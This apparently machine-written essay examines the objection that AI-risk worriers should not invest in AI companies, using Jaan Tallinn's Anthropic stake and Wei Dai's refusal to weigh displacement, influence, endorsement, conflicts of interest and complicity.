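# If you are worried about AI, why invest in it? The objection and the policy-level answer

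## The objection, the investors it was put to, and the terms of the debate

Some of the people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic have also bought shares in the companies that build it. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in the AI company Anthropic, says he often faces the criticism, "if you're concerned with AI then why do you invest in it". Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his money as a co-founder of the internet-calling service Skype and then became a prominent backer of European start-ups (Kahn, 2020, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*). He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, which both work on threats to human survival.

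The question came up again in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports both Tallinn's possible gain of tens of billions of dollars and his estimate, from a 2020 interview, of a one-in-six chance that humanity will not survive the century. The estimate drew on the work of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, and it covers all causes, not AI alone. The size of Tallinn's stake is not public.

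### Three charges in one question

A critic who asks the question may be charging that the investor's decision to invest is inconsistent with his warnings. Either he does not believe them, or he believes them and acts against them. The evidence for this charge or against it is mostly biographical, including what the investor thought when he bought the shares, what he told other people, and what he wanted the shares for.

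A critic may instead argue that the investment brings the danger nearer, because the company uses the money to hire researchers and buy computing power and so reaches a dangerous system sooner. This causal charge depends on the counterfactual effect of the investment, the difference between what happens if the investor puts his money in and what would have happened otherwise, and not on his sincerity. The effect depends largely on displacement, the share of his money that replaces money another investor would have supplied. If he puts in $10 million and somebody else would have put in $9 million of it, displacement is 90 per cent and his decision leaves the company with only $1 million more than it would have had.

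The policy charge is that people who think as he does should not fund this kind of company. A critic who makes it can grant that one investor's cheque changed very little, because she objects to the rule he follows and to what happens when everyone like him follows it.

An investor can answer one of these charges without answering the others. Elon Musk's explanation of his early stake in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in January 2014, is an example. Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk* that Musk told CNBC that June he had backed DeepMind and Vicarious, another AI company, not for the return but because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". Shen (2017) later wrote that worry about dangerous AI had driven Musk to invest in DeepMind. If Musk meant what he said, the charge of inconsistency is much weaker, since someone who fears a technology has a reason to watch it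 closely. But his explanation doesn't establish whether his money made DeepMind move faster.

An investor who thinks AI is harmless doesn't contradict himself by investing in it, but his money may do as much damage as a worried investor's.

If other investors would have fully replaced an investor's money, he could not be blamed for adding to the company's funding, because it would have ended up with the same sum. That would not show that he was sincere. It would not clear his policy either, if those other investors shared his worries and reasoned as he did. A good policy can also include a bad act. For example, a rule of investing in AI and giving away the profits might do good overall across everyone who adopts it, even though one purchase under the rule helped a reckless company grow.

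Tallinn replies that his critics usually imply the causal charge and are wrong about it, but he concedes that the criticism is fair when applied to policies.

### One act and the policy behind it

Suppose a hundred people fish the same lake, which can replace 1,000 fish a year. Each of them catches 20, so they take 2,000 a year and the stock is heading for collapse. If one of them cuts her catch to ten and the others carry on as before, the yearly total drops to 1,990 and the stock still collapses, perhaps in the same year as it would have otherwise. Her restraint saves very few fish, and none if her neighbours catch the ones she leaves.

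That is an act-level judgement, which assesses one person's decision by its own effects, holding fixed how everyone else is disposed to behave. Other people may still react to the decision. For example, the neighbours who catch the spare fish were already disposed to do so when there were fish to catch. Likewise, an act-level judgement of an investment takes into account that another investor might step in.

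A policy-level judgement assesses a rule by what happens if everyone who reasons in a relevantly similar way follows it. If all hundred people adopt the rule "catch ten", they take 1,000 fish and the lake survives. The woman's decision looks futile when judged as a single act but sensible when judged as an instance of the rule, even though the facts about the lake are the same.

The size of the reference class, the set of people who reason similarly enough for one's own policy to be taken to cover their decisions, can determine the verdict. If only five of the hundred think as she does, the rule brings the total down to 1,950 and the lake still collapses. Tallinn borrows a name for this kind of thinking from functional decision theory, a formal theory in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. The lake example shows that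 the distinction between an act and a policy does not depend on that theory.

For investors, the thing to add up is money, and both judgements therefore need some account of how a start-up obtains it.

### How a start-up sells its shares

A young company seldom earns enough to pay for its own growth, so it sells new shares to investors in batches called funding rounds. The rounds are named by letter, with Series A for an early round and Series B for the next. One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price and terms with the company and often supplies a large part of the money. The other investors then join on those terms.

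A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. If a company with 80 shares sells 20 new ones at $1 million each, its valuation is $80 million before the sale (pre-money) and $100 million afterwards (post-money), because the sale adds $20 million in cash. A founder with 40 shares sees her ownership fall from 50% to 40%, a reduction called dilution. Dilution need not make her poorer, since her shares are worth $40 million both before and after the sale, but it means an early investor cannot calculate the value of his stake by applying his original percentage to the latest valuation.

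Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, shows dilution at a larger scale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei's share of the company's main class of stock fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent. He sold about 1.4 per cent of his holding in the offering, but most of the fall came from the new shares.

An investor can own part of a company without controlling it. Companies can issue non-voting shares, which give their holders a claim on the company's value but little or no say in its decisions. Holders of voting shares help elect the board of directors, which normally appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. A large investor may negotiate a seat on the board, or a place as an observer, who attends meetings without a vote.

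Anthropic separates investment from control to an unusual degree. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Strategic partners mostly hold stock with no vote except where the law requires one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An investor can therefore own shares worth billions and have no power to slow the company down.

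Where the buyer's money goes matters most for the causal charge. In a primary investment, the investor buys new shares from the company, which receives the money. In a secondary purchase, he buys existing shares from another holder, and the company receives nothing directly. Anthropic's offering combined the two, but about 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid. Nearly all of the other shares came from the co-founders, who sold 3,378,378 each.

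Buying shares from an existing shareholder instead of the company weakens the causal charge but does not remove it, because demand for old shares can raise the price at which a company sells new ones. It does little to answer the inconsistency charge, because a buyer who thinks the company is dangerous still hopes its shares will rise.

Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and a flotation does not change this immediately. Most of Anthropic's existing holders agreed to a lock-up of up to 180 days, during which they may not sell freely. The Tech Portal gives a limit of 365 days for the co-founders and for holders of more than 0.5 per cent. An investor who plans to give his profits away may therefore have little money to give, even if his shares are worth a great deal.

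### Who invested and who declined

Tallinn first faced the choice with DeepMind, founded in 2010. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he was an early financial supporter and sat on its board. Accounts of his dealings with OpenAI conflict. Kahn called him an early backer. Semafor, which interviewed him later, reported that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research but in the end put no money in.

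Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; James McClave; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn did not take a board seat, but Semafor reported that he wanted somebody he trusted to have one and that he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

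Anthropic's announcement gave no valuation. Two figures are available. NDTV Profit cites the data firm PitchBook for about $461 million, while Wei Dai, who was invited to invest in the initial round, remembers $1 billion. If both figures are post-money, the early investors' $124 million bought about 27 per cent of the company at PitchBook's valuation and about 12 per cent at Dai's.

Moskovitz became a board observer. He told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety" (excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The route his money took is uncertain. NDTV Profit reports that it passed through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he funds, while Anthropic's announcement lists Moskovitz by name.

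The largest early sum came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also funded work on existential risk. FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares after the Series A. The Block dates the purchase to October 2021, but SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates Anthropic's announcement of the $580 million Series B, led by Bankman-Fried, to 29 April 2022. If all of FTX's money belonged to that round, it made up 86 per cent of the total. Anthropic reported that Tallinn took part again, but it did not publish the individual amounts.

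FTX then went bankrupt, and investors bought its Anthropic shares in a series of secondary sales. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the buyers in 2024 included funds managed by Fidelity, which agreed to pay more than $44 million for nearly 1.5 million shares. The $884 million from that sale went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had received FTX's original $500 million, but it received none of the money that Fidelity's funds paid for some of the same shares.

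Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money and for his work on decision theory, has written that he declined the invitation to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. He recalls that outside investors like him would have bought in through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold their shares, and that its manager would have cast the votes. He first mentioned the refusal publicly in 2023. At the November 2026 offering price, Anthropic's valuation, including employees' options and restricted stock, was about 1,500 times the figure Dai remembers, though dilution would have made his own multiple smaller.

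## The case for investing while worried

Tallinn has given several reasons for buying shares in companies whose work he considers dangerous. In 2023 and 2024 he argued mainly that a worried investor could influence an AI company from the inside, and in 2025 mainly that the profits could pay for AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. Both arguments assume that AI companies can easily find other investors. That assumption fits the argument about profits but weakens the argument about influence.

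### Influence from the inside

Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A funding round is limited in size, so if a worried investor supplies part of the money, indifferent investors supply less, and the company has fewer shareholders pressing it to put growth ahead of caution.

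He thought it was "great to have this safety-focused thing" in Anthropic, but he also called the new company "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development everywhere. By the time of the interview, he had decided that his approach, "Plan A", had failed because the companies were worried in private but avoided acting on the worry in public.

He kept investing anyway. A year later he explained his strategy again in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu released on 2 May 2024. He said he wanted to have a voice in the company, to displace investors who do not care, and to avoid accelerating the company, which was why he was "always like a small investor".

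With its unspoken assumption added, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI company with prominent founders will raise the money it wants, whether or not a worried investor takes part.
2. If the worried investor stays out, someone who does not care about the danger will probably take his place.
3. A shareholder has a voice in the company, and a worried shareholder will use it to argue for caution.
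4. A small investor adds little to the speed at which the company develops AI.
5. Therefore, a worried investor who takes a small stake makes the company somewhat safer without making it much faster.

The displacement argument depends on a claim about easy fundraising, which Tallinn did not make in his 2024 answer but made openly in 2025.

If it were certain that other investors would replace all the money an investor withheld, that investor would have no reason to keep the investment small. Keeping it small makes sense as insurance, in case others would have replaced only part of the money.

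Before investing in Anthropic, Tallinn may also have looked for evidence on whether his money would replace another investor's. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms. An offer would show that someone else was willing to invest, but Tallinn's money would fully replace that investment only if Amodei then turned it down. If Anthropic accepted both, it would end up with more money. Ámbito names no source for the story and does not report whether any firm made an offer.

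Whether Tallinn was a small investor in Anthropic depends on whether we count all the money he invested or only the part that other investors would not have replaced. Forbes puts his total investment at about $60 million over the Series A and Series B rounds, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. The two rounds raised $704 million, so he supplied about 8.5 per cent of the total. If other investors would have replaced nine-tenths of his money, his decision gave Anthropic an extra $6 million, less than 1 per cent of what it raised.

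The estimate does not divide the $60 million between the rounds, so his part of the $124 million Series A could have been anything up to nearly half. He also led that round, so it is hard to call his role small, even if the sum was small by the standards of later rounds. "Small" better describes his position at DeepMind, where Ámbito puts his stake at 1 per cent.

### Profits for AI safety

In a written exchange with critics in 2025, Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said that he was open to improving it, and he accepted that the criticism was fair as a judgement on policies. But he set three constraints that any improvement would have to take into account:

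1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. In most of the alternative worlds, he added, venture capital funds Anthropic from the start, as it funded several other companies that grew out of OpenAI.
2. The volume of his philanthropy is correlated with his net worth.
3. His philanthropy is more needed in the worlds where AI progresses faster.

Each constraint is a reason against staying out. If founders can easily raise money elsewhere, a refusal delays them very little. If Tallinn gives more when he is richer, a refusal that leaves him poorer also leaves the groups he funds with less. If those groups need money most when AI is moving fast, the timing of his wealth matters as well as the amount. Shares in AI companies would probably do well at those same times, so holding them would be a form of mission hedging, though Tallinn's third constraint mentions only the need for money,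 not share prices.

A person could accept all three constraints and still refuse to invest, because she thinks the money would speed up AI by a small but unacceptable amount or the donations would achieve too little. To reach Tallinn's conclusion, she would also have to believe that the donations do more good than the investment does harm. When Tallinn tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, he did not find it "obviously better", though he allowed that the difference might still emerge.

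He had hesitated at the time, partly because he worried that investing would signal approval of Anthropic. He discussed this concern in a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent advocates of stopping the development of advanced AI. So he had already considered the objection before he made the 2025 argument.

The prospect of large donations may have played little part in Tallinn's original decision, however. CNBC, as relayed by NDTV Profit, cited people familiar with the 2021 investment who said he did not expect it to be profitable. If that is right, he bought the shares for influence or to support a company he thought comparatively careful, and the argument about donations became important only after the shares had risen. That argument can still be sound, and it is the main one to consider when deciding whether to copy him now, but his reasons in 2021 should be judged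 mainly on influence.

The two arguments also recommend stakes of different sizes. An investor should buy few shares to avoid accelerating a company, but many to fund AI safety from the proceeds, as long as other investors would have supplied the money anyway. Anyone who accepts both aims has to weigh one against the other, which requires estimating how much of their investment would displace other investors' money.

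### What kind of voice Tallinn had

As a shareholder, Tallinn relied mostly on conversation to influence companies. He told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev, in a remark quoted by CzechCrunch, that he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people.

Tallinn could have had more formal power at Anthropic, but he told Hsu's podcast Manifold in April 2026 (*AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*) that he had deliberately stayed off the board because he saw a conflict of interest. He said a seat would have interfered with his work at organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. A director has legal duties to the company, and it would be awkward for one to campaign for a halt to its main line of work.

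Tallinn argued for Muehlhauser as a director instead because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", as he told Semafor. This kept Tallinn free to campaign, but Muehlhauser would have had the same legal duties as any other director, and Tallinn could not have told him how to vote.

Staying off the board seems to have preserved Tallinn's freedom to speak. In December 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, he warned that humanity could face extinction within years if governments did not regulate AI. He also called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). A moratorium would threaten the value of his largest holding. This is good evidence that the shares have not silenced him, but it shows little about his influence inside Anthropic,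 because he could have made the same appeal without owning any.

### Whether Anthropic listened

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause frontier research for six months. Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

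Clark's explanation makes the refusal weaker evidence, because a company with a rule against signing petitions might refuse one it agreed with. But Tallinn's complaint was broader. He saw "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and avoiding public steps that would address the concern. On his account, the companies already shared much of his worry and carried on anyway. For an investor whose method is to talk to people, that is a harder problem than companies failing to understand the danger.

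By 2024 Tallinn had narrowed his expectations. When Hsu asked him on Manifold whether he visited Anthropic's headquarters and told Amodei to stop, he said he did not try, because "that wouldn't work". He might still have influenced smaller decisions, such as how carefully Anthropic tested a model, but he gave no example. He also said that a full-time team now handled his investing and that he spent little time on it, which must limit how often he could talk to the companies he invests in.

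In April 2026 he claimed even less influence. Anthropic had recently delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. When Hsu asked on Manifold whether he had helped bring this about, Tallinn answered, "Not directly." He said that as Anthropic and its board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice". Decisions had also sped up so much that they were hard to follow for someone living outside the San Francisco area, as he does. Later in the conversation he said he did not think he could make an AI company do something it did not want to do.

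Tallinn said in Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) that several funding rounds after the Series A had considerably diluted his firm's holding. Forbes now estimates his stake at 1.15 per cent, according to CzechCrunch. An early investor should therefore expect to have the most influence when the company is small and its technology is least dangerous, and to lose influence as the technology improves.

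It is also unclear how much of Tallinn's access came from his shares. He met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Semafor reported that he met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI, although he never invested in that company. He and Amodei already knew each other and worried about the same things, so Amodei might well have taken his calls at Anthropic even if he hadn't invested. But Tallinn said in 2026 that he had not spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for about two years. A stake in OpenAI might have kept them talking, though they may have lost touch for reasons unrelated to money.

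### Other possible cases of influence

The case for investing to gain a voice would be stronger if someone could point to a company that changed course because of an investor. Tallinn has described two cautious decisions by Anthropic but claimed credit for neither. He told Semafor that the company could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns, and he regarded the Mythos delay as the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves. Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to be careful. According to people who spoke to Semafor, they had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety.

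The same difficulty would arise with almost any safety-minded investor, because such investors tend to choose companies whose founders already agree with them. If the company then behaves cautiously, the investor may have influenced it, or he may have picked cautious founders. Telling the difference would require a specific decision on which the investor changed the founders' minds. Tallinn described no such decision in his interviews of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

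Tallinn's board seat at DeepMind gave him a stronger formal position, but the shareholders lost their say when Google bought the company. He told Manifold he was fairly sure that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, now spends much of his effort dealing with Google's internal politics. An early investor can lose influence through a sale as well as through dilution, and a small shareholder usually cannot stop a sale.

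The closest precedent outside Tallinn's own portfolio is a 2017 grant from Moskovitz's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A board seat gives a funder a much stronger say than conversation does, yet Amodei and his colleagues became dissatisfied enough to leave while Karnofsky was on the board. OpenAI might have been less careful without him, and a director's most useful work often happens in private. Still, the episode is not a clear success for the strategy, because some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff remained unconvinced that the company was on the right path.

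### Founders who can choose their investors

The investor's own argument likely explains the weak record. Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million and has offers worth $150 million. One investor offers $10 million on condition that the company test its models for longer before release. The founders can turn him down and still raise the full amount, so they have little reason to accept his condition.

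Now suppose the company has offers worth exactly $100 million, including his. Turning him down would cost it $10 million, so the founders have a reason to accept his condition. But his investment would also give the company $10 million that it would not otherwise have. He has gained influence, but he can no longer defend investing by saying that his money makes no difference.

Tallinn's claim that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds places Anthropic in the first situation. But Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture capital firms passed on Anthropic for years. If so, Tallinn's money may have given him more leverage than he thinks, and it may also have done more to get the company started. Newcomer also reports that Anthropic aimed to keep every venture firm's stake below 2 per cent so that no single investor would have outsized control, which means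 that buying shares gives an investor little say in the company.

Tallinn has a good reply, based on why the founders accepted his money. He believes that Amodei and his colleagues could have raised a similar amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but chose him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. Founders who turn down other funding for a particular investor presumably value more than his money. They may listen to him because they trust his judgement, whether or not he can threaten to withdraw his investment.

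On this reply, an investor may still have influence, but probably not much. Founders who choose an investor because he shares their concerns already have those concerns. He can still help them think through a hard decision or notice a danger they have missed. He is less likely to change their minds about whether to build the technology at all, the question on which Tallinn and Anthropic disagree most. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was dealing with dangerous things and added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

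He could also argue that a worried investor does some good even if he never voices his concerns, because he takes a place that would have gone to a venture firm, which would have pushed the founders to release products sooner. But if founders with plenty of offers can ignore a worried investor, they can often ignore an impatient one too. Taking an indifferent investor's place helps only where that investor would have had power that the worried one lacks.

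They may have such power because an AI company needs more money every year. The next round is usually larger than the last, and founders have to show the growth that will attract it. Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that AI companies "don't really have much free will" because they have to put out the best model as quickly as possible to build up revenue and investment. Replacing one shareholder in an early round does not remove that pressure, since it comes from future investors and from customers who could go to a competitor.

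Competition limits what an investor can achieve even if the founders agree with him. Tallinn said that both Amodei and Hassabis had called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. He thought neither could bring one about alone, because a company that slows down by itself drops out of the race while the others continue. Hassabis once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but Tallinn said this plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and other competitors appeared. Tallinn had helped fund both DeepMind and Anthropic, so his support for Anthropic may have reduced what his influence at DeepMind could accomplish.

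The argument about donations avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on Amodei or anyone else at the company taking Tallinn's advice. The more easily the founders could have replaced his money, the less harm it did, and he can still spend the profits on AI safety. That is a good reason for the shift in emphasis between 2024 and 2025. The case for investing also becomes more modest, because an investor who relies on this argument has to accept that the company will probably build the same systems, at about the same speed, as it would have with someone else's money.

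## The case for refusing to invest

A person can refuse to buy shares in an AI company without believing that the refusal will slow the company down. Most of Wei Dai's reasons for declining to invest in Anthropic don't depend on slowing it down. They concern what other people would have inferred from his investment, how owning the shares would have affected his judgement, and whether he wanted to take part in the project at all. A venture firm with no interest in safety could have replaced his money, but not the approval of someone known for worrying about safety. Much of the case for refusing therefore holds even if other investors replace all the money withheld.

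### Wei Dai's reasons

Dai has written that he did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea for safety, or that he thought Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough. These are separate views, since an investor could trust Amodei completely and still think that one more competitor would make every company hurry. Dai had formed his impression of Amodei's attitude to safety from a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute", whose ideas Amodei later discussed in interviews. Dai thought it bad manners to discuss a private document in public, so he said nothing about his refusal until 2023.

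Dai also suspected that Anthropic wanted his approval more than his money. It had invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping groups in which concern about AI was common long before it spread. He considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who feared extinction to hold it to account, but the terms of the offer counted against that explanation. The special-purpose vehicle's manager, who would have held the votes, was not known for worrying much about AI. Anthropic said that start-ups often arrange things this way. Dai believed this, but he pointed out that some vehicles pass the votes through to their investors.

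The lack of a vote doesn't prove that Anthropic only wanted endorsements, since a young company has ordinary reasons to prefer one shareholder to thirty. But it removed most of the argument that Dai should invest to gain influence. Tallinn, by contrast, could at least expect regular conversations with the founders.

Dai gave two further reasons. He did not want to be personally involved in activities that he thought increased the risk of extinction, and he did not want his thinking or public statements to become biased in Anthropic's favour. He relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics, and not on functional decision theory, which he said he did not know how to apply to people.

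In 2025, when Dai described his refusal to invest, another participant in the discussion asked for proof that he had not simply expected a poor return. The earliest evidence Dai could offer was his comment from 2023, so the evidence for his motives in 2021 is mostly his own word, as it is for Tallinn's. His arguments can be judged without knowing his motives.

### Investing with a disclaimer

One person replied to Dai that he could have invested and said publicly that nobody should read the investment as an endorsement. This person argued that money from Dai and people who decide as he does was trivial beside Anthropic's other funding, that the founders would become just as rich without it, and that most other investors would not have noticed whether he took part. The same person thought Dai had already proved his sincerity and warned against a "purity spiral", in which members of a group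 compete to show how little they will compromise.

Another participant answered with four objections:

1. Many investors are interested in Anthropic now, but early investors made a much larger difference.
2. Most of Anthropic's early talent worked there because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it. That endorsement therefore accounts for a large part of the company's value, and more investment from such people would have added to it.
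3. An investor who calls the company bad for the world will find himself shut out of later funding rounds at the very least, and companies usually ask their investors, without saying so outright, to keep such opinions to themselves.
4. A stake in a leading AI company is a "huge moral hazard" to its owner, who loses money if he criticises the company effectively or wins regulation that hurts it. He also enters a social circle whose members will press him to take the company's side.

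Only the first objection depends on the money, and whether it holds depends on who else would have invested in 2021. When the exchange took place, Anthropic was planning a round at a valuation of $170 billion. A cheque from Dai would have been negligible in that round, but not in the $124 million Series A.

The third objection is hard to check, because a company that excludes a critic does not have to tell anyone why. Tallinn has criticised Anthropic openly and still owns a large stake, but this does not refute the objection. He told Semafor of his disappointment in April 2023, a year after Anthropic announced the Series B, the last round in which he is known to have invested, and an investor who already owns his shares can speak more freely than one who hopes to buy more. The objection also applies less to a person who wants to invest only once, and a founder who wants to be publicly associated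 with a sceptical investor may tolerate some scepticism.

A disclaimer also comes too late for early recruits if the investor publishes it years after investing. In 2025, one of Tallinn's critics suggested that he publish his specific concerns about a company before he invests, so that engineers thinking of applying could read them. That would answer much of the second objection, provided the founders still accepted the money.

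The participant who raised the four objections did not think them decisive in every case. The participant wrote that at least one investor in Anthropic and other AI companies, left unnamed, had plausibly made the right choice, but that the vast majority of such investors had done nothing to counteract these problems and had caused harm.

### From a backer's name to a stronger model

The argument about endorsement depends on a chain of events. A company attracts backers known for their concern about AI and publicizes their support. Researchers who share that concern see the names and conclude that the company is probably careful. Some who would otherwise have stayed away decide to join. Their work makes the company's models more capable, which attracts customers and further investment.

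Anthropic certainly took the first of these steps, since its Series A announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz. The second seems reasonable, because an applicant cannot easily judge the character of people she has never met and so looks at who trusts them. But a backer's trust is useful evidence only if the backer can judge character himself. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes a writer who felt only marginally better able to judge the character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. He thought that supporting Anthropic without trusting its leaders only added another player to an arms race.

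The third step is the hardest to establish. Anthropic does employ a large part of the field. One critic who kept spreadsheets of people working on AI safety within effective altruism guessed that about 55 per cent of them, weighted by talent, worked at Anthropic, though another participant in the discussion doubted it. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that investors drew them there. Several of the founders were already well-known researchers, and a recruit who respected Amodei's research may not have considered who the shareholders were. The pay was good, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, recommended working there.

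Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose that Anthropic hired fifty people early on, that thirty of them cared enough about safety to consider who the investors were, and that the investors' names tipped the decision for one in ten of those thirty, or three people. If two of the three would otherwise have built models at OpenAI or DeepMind, the number of people doing frontier research rises by only one, although Anthropic gains three. If all three would otherwise have done safety research at a university or a non-profit, the number rises by three, and independent safety research loses three people.

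What the recruits do matters too. A researcher who tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities may reduce the risk, while one who makes training more efficient may increase it. Some work does both. For example, teaching a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some respects but also easier to sell.

When a critic put the recruiting argument to Tallinn in 2025, he replied that pointing to "aligned" investors had plausibly helped with initial recruiting, but that this was unclear to him. He was more confident that the founders could have replaced his money. His answer is fair, since neither he nor his critics have produced testimony from early employees about why they joined. But conceding that the recruiting effect is plausible is important, because the damage from his approval would remain even if other investors would have replaced every dollar he put in.

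The argument applies more strongly to some investors than to others. The lead investor's name appears first in the announcement, and his presence may reassure other investors with the same worries. A fifth or sixth worried investor adds little. Dai would have held his shares through a special-purpose vehicle, so the public might never have seen his name, though Anthropic could still have mentioned him privately to applicants.

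Dai's refusal also didn't warn anyone, because he did not mention it publicly for about two years. An engineer choosing a job in 2021 could not have learned from it. A private refusal withholds approval, which was his stated aim, but recruits can learn that a knowledgeable person considered the company and declined to invest only if the refusal is public.

### The investor's own judgement

Dai's worry about bias applies to anyone whose stake is large enough to matter to them, whether or not the company received their money. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its public offering price, so Tallinn's stake, which Forbes estimated at 1.15 per cent, would be worth roughly $17 billion. A law that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost him about $1.7 billion. Few people can be sure that owning the shares wouldn't affect their judgment of such a law.

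The bias can mislead even an honest investor, because he may read good news about the company more eagerly than bad, or talk about AI mostly with its employees. Refusing to invest avoids this problem. Disclosing a stake helps other people discount what the investor says, but it does not help him correct his own estimate of the danger.

Tallinn accepts part of this reasoning, since he stayed off Anthropic's board to avoid a conflict of interest. Dai applies the same caution to owning shares, and so refuses to invest. A shareholder does not have a director's legal duties, but a shareholder with most of his fortune in one company may feel the conflict more strongly than a director with a small stake.

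Tallinn called for a moratorium despite his stake, but his case is unusual. He had been warning about AI for more than a decade before the shares became valuable, he was already rich, and he had a reputation to protect. A younger investor with no public record and most of her savings in Anthropic could more easily adjust her opinions without anyone, including herself, noticing.

An investor who plans to give his profits away still has a conflict of interest, because the prospect of funding good work can bias him just as the prospect of buying a yacht can. He may find it easier to excuse a company's decision if he thinks its rising share price will pay for fifty more researchers. The people he funds acquire a similar interest. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the case in which an AI company's staff become the main donors to the groups meant to oversee it.

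The conflict of interest is a drawback, but some people may be able to manage it by letting somebody else decide when to sell, or by writing down before they invest what would make them call for a halt. These precautions protect less well than not owning the shares. They make most sense for an investor with a good chance of influencing the company. Dai had no vote and no role there, and so lacked that chance.

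### Taking part in a wrong one does not cause

The arguments so far all appeal to the effects of investing, even if those effects come through reputation and bias instead of money. Some people would refuse to invest even without such effects. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion, a shareholder describes selling stock in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Yudkowsky. The shareholder did not think the sale would change the course of AI, but did not want "to invest in the end of humanity".

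Another participant estimated that the sale would have little effect. They assumed that selling $300,000 of Microsoft stock lowers the share price by one cent for one month, and that a fall of $200, from a price of about $300, would raise Microsoft's borrowing rate from 2 to 4 per cent. A one-cent fall would then raise the rate by 0.0001 percentage points. On debts of about $60 billion, the extra interest would be $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes on AI, the sale would cut its AI budget by $500.

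The person who made the estimate said the inputs were guesses, and another participant objected that Microsoft might spend much more than a tenth of each additional dollar on AI. Even the full $5,000 would be less than 2 per cent of the stake. The result applies to somebody who buys a few Anthropic shares on the stock market today, but not to Anthropic's Series A, in which the company received everything the investors paid.

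A third participant also thought the consequences gave little reason to sell, but felt that profiting from actions that might destroy humanity was wrong "in a way that consequentialist ethics does not adequately capture". Consequentialism is the view that only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong. Several philosophers have tried to explain how a person can do wrong by joining in something that would have happened anyway.

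Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, uses the example of the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew could have saved the city by staying at home. If each airman is accountable only for the difference he made, hardly anyone is accountable for the firestorm. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. On his account, an airman is accountable for the bombing even if somebody else would have taken his seat.

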